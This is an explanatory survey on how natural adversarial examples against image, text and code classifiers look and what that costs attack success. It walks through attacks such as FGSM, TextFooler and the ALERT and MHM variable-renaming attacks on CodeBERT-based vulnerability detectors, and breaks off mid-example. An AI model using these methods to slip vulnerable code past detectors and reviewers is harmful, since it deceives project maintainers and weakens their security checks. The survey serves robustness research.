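# Naturalness of adversarial examples in images, text and code, and its cost in attack success

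## What adversarial examples are and what counts as natural in images, text and code

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or generated so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. The best-known early examples were photographs, and researchers have since built the same kind of attack against models that process text or program code.

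Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They started from a picture that a neural network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change to its pixels that would make the network give some other label of their choosing. With $x$ for the picture, $r$ for the change, $f$ for the network and $l$ for the wanted label, the task is to

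$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,$$

with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search. For every picture they tried, it found a version that the network got wrong and that people could hardly tell from the original. In one set, the network took every altered photograph for an ostrich.

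Random noise causes far fewer errors than crafted changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the model still classified about half correctly. Crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples are still an unsolved problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes them to a gap between machine and human perception: the set of images that a network confidently places in a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images that people would place there.

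Adversarial examples have been expected to look natural from the start, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines one as a "naturally-looking input". How an attacker can meet this requirement depends on the kind of input, since a pixel can change by an amount too small to see and a word can't. A naturalness constraint is a rule that rejects candidate changes as unnatural, which leaves fewer changes to try and may lower the attack's success rate. The cost of naturalness is the number of percentage points by which that rate falls under such a rule when the search method and number of tries stay the same.

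### Victim models, access and the success rate

The victim model is the model that an attack tries to fool. Here is one small case from each domain.

- A classifier labels a photograph "panda". An attacker adds a faint, carefully computed pattern, and the classifier now labels the picture "gibbon" with high confidence. OpenAI uses this demonstration to introduce the subject.
- A sentiment classifier labels the review line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative. Change "film" to "films" and the label becomes positive. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give this case for a version of the language model BERT trained on film reviews.
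- A short C function checks whether a buffer is empty, and its argument has the name `buffer`. Rename the argument `queue` throughout and the program runs exactly as before, but the victim model's answer flips from right to wrong. The case comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, who found it with ALERT, an attack that chooses variable names to fit the code. Consistent renaming of this kind is identifier substitution.

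Attackers differ in what they know about the victim model. In a white-box attack they can see its insides, parameters included. The panda attack is of this type. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the pattern in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$J$ is the training loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\theta$ are the model's parameters, and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction.

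In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, typically a label and a confidence score. Yang and colleagues consider this setting more practical because companies usually run their models on remote servers. Each try uses one query, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate. For a victim model $M$ and a set $X$ of inputs that $M$ handles correctly, with $x'$ the version of $x$ that the attack produces,

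$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x') \neq M(x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and an attack finds a misclassified version of 450 of those, the attack success rate is 50%. The classifier's accuracy after the attack is 45%, because accuracy counts all 1,000 inputs. $X$ is restricted to inputs that the model first got right because an attacker could otherwise leave a misclassified input unchanged and count the existing error as a success.

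This formula doesn't include human judgment. An output $x'$ still counts as adversarial if no reader would accept it as genuine, or if its correct answer has changed. The attacker or experimenter has to add rules to make adversarial examples natural.

### Images: from an invisible change to a plausible picture

In the image literature, that rule was at first a norm bound, which limits the size of the change to the pixels. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that changed, $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length above, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. A typical bound requires $\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$.

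Goodfellow and colleagues justified this last norm by the limited precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than the camera or the file format can record, a classifier should give the same answer. In the panda example, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion of pixel values.

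The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger $\epsilon$ makes the attack more likely to work and the change easier for a person to detect. Even in 2014, changes within the bound were not always invisible. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white. They argued that these pictures are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read them without difficulty. That people can still read the digit is little evidence that the picture looks unaltered.

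The norms also match human vision poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people barely notice when a picture is slightly rotated or shifted, yet the $L_p$ distance is large. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while the distance stays small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the more general point that closeness in norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

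So some researchers dropped the bound. An unrestricted attack may recolour a wall, change a texture or produce a whole new picture, provided the result is plausible. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) gives the broadest definition. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of all images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give and $f(x)$ the label that the model gives. Then the unrestricted adversarial examples are

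$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Images within a norm bound of a correctly labelled original are a subset of these. The definition is simple, but the difficult part is $\mathcal{O}$, since someone has to decide which images look realistic.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, made that part testable for altered photographs. They ask that people still give the picture its original label, that the model give a different one, and that people not rate the altered pictures as noticeably more modified than the originals. In symbols the last condition is

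$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big| \leq \Delta,$$

where $R_H$ is the human rating of how modified a picture looks and $\Delta$ is a tolerance, which they set at 0.2. Since the condition compares averages, an attack can presumably pass with a few odd-looking pictures in the batch.

An altered picture counts as natural if it fits the collection that the original came from, regardless of its photographic quality. This is sensible because ImageNet, the standard set of test photographs, contains many older pictures with low resolution and uneven lighting. An altered picture with the same defects fits in there, though it might look strange in a modern photo album.

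### Text: four constraints

Text has no equivalent of an invisible pixel change, because two different strings always differ visibly. Morris and colleagues therefore replaced imperceptibility with four kinds of constraint, and which ones an attack must meet depends on the attack. They illustrated each constraint with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

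| Constraint | Change that breaks it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | "a winter's day" for "a summer's day" | The line has a different meaning |
| Grammaticality | "Shall I compares thee" | The line has a grammatical error |
| Overlap | "5umm3r's" for "summer's", with more garbling elsewhere | Too many characters differ from the original |
| Non-suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee" | A reader may suspect that someone has modified the line |

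Overlap is the most mechanical of the four because a program can check it with an edit distance, such as the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two strings. A limit on edit distance suits an attacker who is willing to misspell words but wants readers to work out the intended words.

Non-suspicion is the hardest to define because it depends on where the text appears. "Gonna" is unremarkable in a text message but stands out in a sonnet from the 1590s, since its first recorded use dates from 1806. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sentence that would seem normal in a kindergartner's homework but suspicious in an academic paper.

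Attacks on text differ in the constraints they impose. Those that swap characters do not require the result to be grammatical, and those that paraphrase whole sentences do not limit edit distance. Two attacks may therefore have very different success rates just because their constraints differ.

### Code: one channel for the machine, one for people

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer does. The natural-language channel consists mainly of comments and the names of variables and functions. Computers ignore it, but developers use it to avoid working through the program in their heads. A reader can tell what a function named `quicksort` does more quickly from its name than by stepping through the algorithm.

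This split lets an attacker change the names in a program without changing how it runs, as long as the renaming is consistent and the new names don't clash with existing ones. Neither images nor ordinary text offer this freedom. Poorly chosen names hinder only the human reader. In the buffer example, Yang and colleagues show that an older attack also fooled the model, by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The program runs the same with this name as with `queue`, but a developer would wonder what a command handler was doing there.

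What do developers expect to see, then? Mostly what they have seen before. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, called code natural in the sense that people at work produce it, and conjectured that it would be repetitive and predictable for that reason. They tested this with n-gram models, simple language models that predict each word or symbol from the few before it. The score was cross-entropy, the average surprise per symbol:

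$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1 \ldots a_{i-1}),$$

where $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ are the words or symbols of the document and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $2^H$, and one can read it as the number of equally likely options that the model faces at each step.

They trained on 90% of each collection and tested on the remaining 10%. For English, the score fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the model used more context. For ten Java projects, with comments removed, it fell below 2 bits in some cases. These lower scores correspond to a perplexity of roughly 250 options per step for English and fewer than 4 for those Java cases.

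Java's rigid syntax might explain part of this, but not all of it. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on each of the other nine, and it always did worse than on its own project. If syntax were the only cause, it would have done about equally well on all of them. Each project has its own vocabulary and habits, as does each type of software, such as mail programs or web tools. A variable name can therefore be natural in one codebase and odd in another.

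People may not find a predictable program natural. Casalnuovo and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which language models' scores correlated with human readers' preferences. This gives some support for using perplexity as a stand-in for naturalness, though it could still misjudge many individual programs.

### Naturalness is separate from validity

Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" leaves good English, and a reader who didn't know the poem would find nothing wrong with it. But the new line has a different meaning, so the correct answer may well have changed for a model that has to tell a compliment from an insult. If it has, the line is natural but not a valid adversarial example for that task.

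In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) call a text valid if people see in it the same property of interest as in the original, which for a classifier means the same label. They call it natural if people think a human wrote it. A text can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, "5umm3r's day" keeps its meaning but looks tampered with. They also discuss a fake-news item altered to evade a detector, which now mentions a "Donald Hobo", a name any reader would notice is wrong.

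Validity depends on whether a change preserves the correct answer, which usually, but not always, means preserving the meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label.

The distinction between validity and naturalness matters for the success rate. If an attack on a film-review classifier turns a negative review into one that people read as positive, and the classifier then answers "positive", the formula counts a success even though the classifier is right. An unnatural but valid example causes a real error, whether or not it is useful in practice.

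Validity is harder to ensure in some domains than in others. In code, it is easy to ensure for tasks that depend on what a program does, because renaming a function's variables does not remove a security hole. For images, a sufficiently small norm bound lets experimenters keep the original label without human checks, but large, unrestricted changes lose that guarantee. Text is more difficult because changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving it grammatical.

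### When a person looks at the input

None of this need trouble an attacker if nobody looks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers would actually have to preserve, and sorted the possibilities by how tightly they bind:

1. The change must be indistinguishable from no change at all.
2. The content must survive, though the change may be obvious.
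3. The input must look genuine, with no particular original to resemble.
4. The input must carry some payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
5. Anything goes.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers need to be able to follow the fight, but they are on the attacker's side and will happily put up with cropping or a film of a television screen. Morris and colleagues see the same tacit collusion among people who download an illegally shared PDF, who know that someone has altered it and do not care.

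Malware has to run, but it doesn't have to look like anything in particular. Nobody is watching when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition, so that attack doesn't have to look natural either.

Other attackers do have to fool people. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group whose faces are on a list of banned visitors, where cameras check for matches and guards patrol the entrance. A disguise has to prevent a match and, because of the guards, also pass as an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. Hiding a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement is a similar case if someone is in the room to hear it and the device does not answer aloud.

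It is less clear whether spam has to read naturally. Gilmer and colleagues treat the advertisement as a payload that has to arrive in whatever form. Dyrmishi and colleagues group spam with phishing and fake news, which are meant for human readers and lose their effect if those readers suspect a machine wrote them. Both can be right about different messages, since an advertisement may still work when it is clumsily worded, but an email that pretends to come from the reader's bank depends on trust.

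The person who sees adversarial code is usually a reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers on the Eclipse and Mozilla projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad variable names or breaches of coding conventions. To get a vulnerable function into a shared codebase, an attacker therefore has to get it past reviewers as well as the automated detector. If the detector is the only check, the variable names don't need to look natural.

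Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attack would require a strictly indistinguishable change, the standard that norm bounds approximate, and found no compelling case. A subtle change can help because it gives the attacker deniability and may keep the attack working for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will normally make a visible one or pick a different starting point. Even in the much-discussed attack where a stop sign is altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, the attacker could simply knock the sign over instead.

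That criticism does not apply to the weaker requirement, which is only that people notice nothing odd. The guard, the code reviewer and the bank customer have no original to compare with. How much they notice depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to be suspicious.

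## Why a naturalness constraint should lower attack success, and when it need not

An attacker who has to get past a guard or a code reviewer has fewer usable changes than one who only has to fool a model, so they should succeed less often. This reasoning holds exactly in one idealised case, but the attacks behind published success rates differ from that case in several ways.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, separate three parts of an attack on text: the candidate pool, the search method and the query budget. The pool is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may try, and the search method picks which of them to try and in what order. They write the pool for an input $x$ as

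$$S(x) = \{T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every } j\},$$

where $T$ is a change such as swapping a word, and each $C_j$ is a yes-or-no rule such as "the grammar is correct". A naturalness constraint is one more such rule, so it can only shrink the pool.

### The subset inequality

Let $A(x)$ be the pool without a naturalness constraint and $N(x)$ the natural candidates in it, so that $N(x) \subseteq A(x)$. Suppose the attacker could try every candidate. The attack on $x$ then succeeds whenever the pool contains at least one version that the victim model $M$ gets wrong, and the highest possible success rate for a pool $P$ is

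$$s^*(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x') \neq M(x) \text{ for some } x' \in P(x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

Every natural candidate that fools the model is also in the larger pool, and therefore

$$s^*(N) \leq s^*(A).$$

This assumes that both sides of the comparison use the same victim model and inputs $X$, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Any validity check must apply to both pools, the larger pool must contain every natural candidate, and the search must be exhaustive.

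The inequality does not determine how much attack success drops. An attack needs only one natural candidate that works, so a naturalness rule could remove 99% of the candidates without lowering the maximum success rate.

Exhaustive search is rarely possible. A text with $W$ words and $T$ substitutes for each word has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$ for 20 words with ten substitutes each.

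### An invented example

In a made-up example, a model handles 100 programs correctly. An attacker who may use any variable name can make the model fail on 60 of them, and one who must use natural names can make it fail on 20. The naturalness constraint therefore lowers the highest achievable attack success rate by 40 percentage points.

| Names allowed | Programs that some name breaks | Found by a simple search | Found by a better search |
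|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 60 | 15 | nobody has run it |
| Natural only | 20 | 10 | 18 |

With the simple search, requiring natural names lowers measured success by 5 points. If a later paper uses the better search with natural names and compares its 18 successes with the old attack's 15, naturalness will seem to have no downside, or even to raise success. But the ceiling for natural names is still 20, which is 40 points lower than the ceiling without the constraint. The new attack finds more successes because its better search comes closer to the lower ceiling.

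### When measured success does not fall

A shorter list can help an attacker who has few queries. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a variable could take 1,000 names, 10 of which fool the model. Of the 1,000, 50 are natural, and 2 of those fool it. An attacker who tries 20 names at random succeeds about 18% of the time with the long list and about 64% with the short one. With 1,000 queries this advantage disappears. It also depends on natural names fooling the model more often per try, which they may not do. A model trained on ordinary code may well handle ordinary names better than strange ones, and then the constraint lowers attack success even with few queries.

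The query limit also affects which search method performs best. Yoo and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 queries per text. On reviews, methods that rank words by importance and then replace them one at a time did well within a few queries, but slower, more thorough searches eventually overtook them. The drop in attack success from a naturalness constraint may therefore be different at 200 queries than at 20,000.

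A greedy search is not exhaustive even with an unlimited budget, because it takes the change that looks best at each step and never goes back. An unnatural word may look best at first but lead to a dead end, which the search would have avoided if a naturalness constraint had removed that word from the candidates.

A better search can hide the loss, as in the invented example, and something similar happens in Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT on Yelp reviews. They drew substitutes from two dictionaries, WordNet and HowNet, with somewhat different similarity checks. A greedy search that replaced words in random order succeeded on 53.9% of reviews with WordNet and 72.3% with HowNet. Particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of altered texts at once, reached 74.9% and 96.6%, but used roughly 100 times as many queries per success. Comparing the swarm on WordNet with the random-order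 search on HowNet would make WordNet look slightly better for an attacker, although its success rate was about 20 points lower with either method. Neither dictionary's set of substitutes contains the other's, so these gaps don't measure how much a naturalness constraint lowers success.

Looser constraints can also pass for a better search. TextFooler, a greedy attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, had a higher published success rate than the older GeneticAttack, which breeds altered texts with a genetic algorithm. But TextFooler accepted words with an embedding similarity of 0.5, where GeneticAttack required 0.75. (Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words' numerical representations, a stand-in for likeness of meaning.) Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints and attacked BERT on film reviews:

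| Constraints | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter on meaning and grammar | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate both times, so TextFooler's lead had come from its looser rules. A better search could not make up for a loss this large. Under the strict rules, the genetic algorithm used more than 40 times as many queries as TextFooler, and its success rate was 1.4 points higher. The measured drop was slightly larger with the genetic algorithm, at 83.0 points instead of 80.5, because it gained more under the looser rules, which gave it a larger pool to search.

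Finally, an attacker may swap one constraint for another, as unrestricted image attacks swap the norm bound for plausibility. A recoloured wall can look real and lie far outside the bound, while a picture full of visible noise can lie inside a generous one. Neither set then contains the other, and the inequality does not rank them. With $B$ for the pictures within the bound and $R$ for the realistic ones, it gives only

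$$s^*(B \cap R) \leq \min\{s^*(B),\, s^*(R)\}.$$

If the bound is so tight that everything inside it looks real, then $B$ is a subset of $R$, and dropping the bound can only raise the maximum possible success rate. A high success rate for an unrestricted attack is therefore no evidence that a naturalness constraint leaves attack success unchanged.

### Pixels against short lists

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. A common norm bound lets each number change by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, which allows about $10^{3780}$ altered pictures. A rule that bans nearly all of them still leaves an enormous number, and an attacker with access to the model can use the gradient to search them. Attacks on text and code choose replacement words and names from lists. A strict rule may leave a word with one substitute or none, and if no word has any, the attack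 fails. Morris and colleagues' greedy attack made 77.0 queries on average under the loose rules and 27.1 under the strict ones, presumably because it ran out of substitutes to try.

So an invisibility rule should reduce an image attacker's success only a little, and even less for larger pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, many of them with defences. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. Between the smallest and largest size, this figure fell about sixfold for the most robust networks on photographs of food, and more than twentyfold on AI-generated pictures,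 where the task was to name the generator.

The change is smaller only when measured per pixel. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixel values as the smallest, so the total squared change to the food photographs rose about sevenfold. Viewers probably respond more to the strength of the change at each point than to the total, and in that sense large pictures are easier to alter invisibly.

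Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also compared the distortion needed to make the network give one particular wrong label with the distortion needed to cause any error. On pictures of vegetable seeds, the ratio was 3.8 at 64 pixels and 2.3 at 400, but it did not fall steadily on the AI-generated pictures. Requiring a particular label is different from requiring naturalness, but the seed result fits the idea that a constraint hinders an attack less when the attacker has more directions to choose from.

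Longer texts may help an attacker in a similar way, since they offer more words to replace. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, greedy search succeeded more often on long Yelp reviews than on single sentences from film reviews, whichever source of substitute words it used. The two datasets differ in other ways, though, so length may not explain the gap. A reader can also see every replaced word, however long the text is.

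It is still unclear why larger pictures are easier to attack. A well-known family of theorems relies on the fact that, in a cube with very many dimensions, most points lie close to the edge of any large region. In a version by Shafahi and colleagues, the chance that the model misclassifies a picture, or that an adversarial example exists within a mean squared change $\gamma$, is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n \gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

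Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, and $U$ is the highest density that the picture's class reaches in the cube. If $U$ stayed fixed, the bound would approach 1 as $n$ grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real classes occupy and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially, which makes $U$ grow. With their estimates the bound falls below zero, which makes it uninformative because a probability is never negative. They leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the design of the networks. Even where the theorem applies, it covers every nearby point in the cube, not just natural pictures.

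### Adversarial examples among realistic pictures

A stricter rule would require the altered picture to be one that could have occurred. Researchers often describe realistic images as a manifold, a thin curved sheet inside the space of all possible pixel grids. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reports that 784-pixel images of handwritten digits vary in only about 13 to 38 independent directions, depending on the method of estimation. It also proves, for simple two-layer networks, that a wider gap between the number of pixels and the number of directions lets a smaller change fool the network, if the change is allowed to leave the sheet. The useful signal lies along the sheet, so training does little to make the network give sensible outputs off it.

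*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* suggests how rare natural candidates are. Its experiments started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident of a class. For a standard network on small photographs, the resulting images looked like noise and spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those whose generated images spread over fewer dimensions were harder to attack. Rarity makes natural adversarial examples hard to find but does not rule them out, and the ceiling on attack success depends only on whether one exists.

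Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked directly for adversarial examples on the sheet of realistic pictures. They first explained why ordinary attacks leave the sheet. Training brings the loss close to zero on realistic pictures, so the loss hardly changes along the sheet and its gradient points almost straight off it. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the sheet at once. Their measurements on letters and handwritten characters agreed with this explanation.

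To stay on the sheet, they used an encoder that turns a picture into a short code $z$ and a decoder that turns codes back into pictures. The attack changes the code by $\zeta$:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq \eta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $f$ the classifier and $y$ the correct label. The limit $\eta$ applies to the code and not to the pixels. An on-manifold adversarial example must also still have $y$ as its most probable true label, which builds validity into the definition.

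Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples for synthetic letters, handwritten characters, clothing and faces, including an "8" without its tail and a pullover without its collar. These were "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary adversarial examples. More training data made them rarer, in step with ordinary test errors, but hardly changed the success of ordinary attacks. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that the model might really meet. If so, requiring strict naturalness should lower attack success by more as models become more accurate, because the highest possible success rate for natural attacks falls while the rate for ordinary attacks stays about the same.

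Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, measured the same difficulty by the size of the change an attack needs. They ran one gradient attack in three forms: unrestricted, confined to an approximate sheet, and confined to directions off it. The off-sheet attack needed only slightly larger changes than the unrestricted one, but the on-sheet attack needed much larger ones. The on-sheet changes were also visibly meaningful, such as shortening and colouring a plane's wings to turn it into a bird. If such changes go far enough, the picture does show a bird and is no longer a valid adversarial example.

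*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022), however, found that on real datasets its on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, even against models trained to resist attack. This need not contradict the subset inequality, because on-manifold and off-manifold candidates are different sets and neither contains the other. A small change to a latent code can also change many pixels by a large amount. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, so each team tests its own approximation. An attack can also make changes that look sensible and still leave the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes an attack that concentrated on a meaningful part of the picture but owed most of its effect to the off-manifold component.

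Theory of this kind cannot tell us how much a naturalness constraint lowers attack success for a particular model. We would need to know the exact set of natural inputs and the true maximum success rate for each pool of inputs, and no attack can search all the pictures within even a small norm bound. Experimenters instead subtract one underestimate from another, so the result may be too high or too low. In code, an attack can try every natural renaming if there are few variables and few natural names. A function with one variable and 50 natural names takes only 50 queries, but five such variables have more than 300 million combinations.

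## ALERT, an attack that chooses variable names to fit the code

An attack on code can rarely try every combination of names, so the choice of names matters. ALERT, which Yang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2022, uses a language model trained on code to generate names that suit the surrounding program. Yang and colleagues describe it as the first attack on code models to require naturalness. It remains a standard baseline, and *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes it as one. Yang and colleagues designed ALERT to improve on MHM, an older attack that ignores naturalness and searches differently.

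### MHM: random names from a fixed list

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced MHM because attacks designed for ordinary text break programs. When the text attack GeneticAttack was tried on C and C++ programs, it misled the victim model on 92.5% of them, but only 11.1% of those altered programs were valid code. Counting only valid programs, its success rate was 10.3%. MHM avoids this problem by only renaming identifiers.

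The letters stand for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, after a standard method of random sampling. In each round, the attack does the following:

1. It picks one of the program's identifiers at random, with equal chances for each.
2. It picks a new name at random from a fixed list, leaving out names that the program already defines.
3. It queries the victim model with the renamed program and decides whether to keep the change.

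With $M(x)[y]$ for the victim's confidence in the correct label $y$ before the change and $M(x')[y]$ for its confidence afterwards, MHM keeps the change with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1 - M(x')[y]}{1 - M(x)[y]}\right\}.$$

MHM therefore always keeps a name that lowers the victim's confidence, and sometimes keeps one that raises it. If confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the ratio is 0.30/0.40, so MHM keeps the new name three times out of four. Keeping worse names helps it get out of dead ends but also uses up queries.

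Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on models that identify which of 104 programming exercises a program solves. Of 1,000 programs that each model had classified correctly, MHM succeeded on 71.3% for a network that processes code as a sequence of symbols and 92.1% for one that processes its syntax tree. All the altered programs still compiled and gave the same results as the originals. In one, MHM changed `sushu`, romanised Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model relied on names that happened to go with particular exercises.

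Zhang and colleagues mention that MHM does not try to prefer similar names, such as `cnt` for `count`. This is why it renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, where ALERT chose `queue`. A developer would not accept such a long name, and Yang and colleagues add that a very long name can change the model's output by its length alone, because the model splits it into many pieces.

### How ALERT builds its list of names

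Yang and colleagues attacked models they had fine-tuned from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two public language models for code. Both had learned, among other things, to fill in hidden pieces of a program from the surrounding code, and ALERT uses this ability to suggest new variable names. The attacker needs a copy of the public model that the victim model was fine-tuned from, but no access to the victim's internals.

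The steps are easier to follow on a short program. This one is invented, and so are all the suggested names and confidence scores that go with it:

```c
int sum(int *data, int dataLen)
{
    int total = 0;
    while (dataLen > 0)
        total += data[--dataLen];
    return total;
}
```

ALERT first finds the variables it can rename without changing what the program does, here `data`, `dataLen` and `total`. It then splits each name into sub-tokens, the fragments in which these models read text, so `dataLen` becomes `data` and `Len`. Splitting lets a model handle names that are not in its vocabulary.

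Next, the public model predicts likely replacements for each sub-token, given the rest of the program. For `Len` these might be `Size`, `Count` and `Num`. ALERT then joins the sub-tokens back into whole names, such as `dataSize` and `arrLen`. In the experiments, it generated 60 candidate names for each occurrence of a variable.

A name can fit the surrounding code and still mean something quite different from the original. ALERT therefore ranks the 60 names by embedding similarity to the original and keeps the top 30. It puts each candidate into the program and uses the public model to compute embeddings for the candidate's sub-tokens, which depend on the surrounding code. It then joins these embeddings into one vector and compares it with the vector for the original name.

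ALERT does this separately for each occurrence of a variable and merges the lists, so a variable that appears several times can end up with more than 30 candidate names. It then removes duplicates, reserved words and anything else the language does not allow as a name. It also avoids names that already occur in the program. In the example, `sum` would be a good replacement for `total`, but the function already has that name.

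ALERT ranks the candidate names for each variable by similarity and keeps the top 30, with no minimum similarity. If a variable has only five good alternatives, the other 25 names it keeps are poor ones.

### Greedy search, then a genetic algorithm

ALERT now has to decide which variable to rename first. It replaces one occurrence of a variable with a placeholder for an unknown word and measures how far the victim's confidence falls. For the token at position $i$ in program $c$, with $c^*_{-i}$ for the program with the placeholder in that position, the importance score is

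$$IS_i = M(c)[y] - M(c^*_{-i})[y].$$

Renaming a variable changes all its occurrences at once, so ALERT adds up their scores:

$$OIS_{var} = \sum_{i \in var[pos]} IS_i,$$

where $var[pos]$ is the set of positions at which the variable appears. A variable that matters little in any one place can still rank high if it appears often.

Suppose the victim model is a vulnerability detector that correctly labels the example as clean with a confidence of 0.80, and that its answer changes once that confidence falls below 0.50. The scores might be as follows.

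| Variable | Fall in confidence at each occurrence | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | 0.06, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.13 |
| `dataLen` | 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.10 |
| `data` | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04 |

The greedy search starts with `total` and queries the victim with each natural name for it. None changes the victim's answer, but `result` gives the lowest confidence, 0.66, so ALERT keeps that name and moves on to `dataLen`. The best name for `dataLen` is `dataSize`, which lowers the confidence to 0.58, and the best for `data` is `values`, which lowers it to 0.53. ALERT has now renamed all three variables and the victim is still right, so the greedy search has failed.

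The genetic algorithm takes over from there. It represents each attempt as a list of pairs, called a chromosome, with one pair for each variable and its current name. The starting population has as many chromosomes as the program has variables. Each makes only one of the changes that the greedy search found and leaves the other names alone:

- ⟨`total`: `result`, `dataLen`: `dataLen`, `data`: `data`⟩
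- ⟨`total`: `total`, `dataLen`: `dataSize`, `data`: `data`⟩
- ⟨`total`: `total`, `dataLen`: `dataLen`, `data`: `values`⟩

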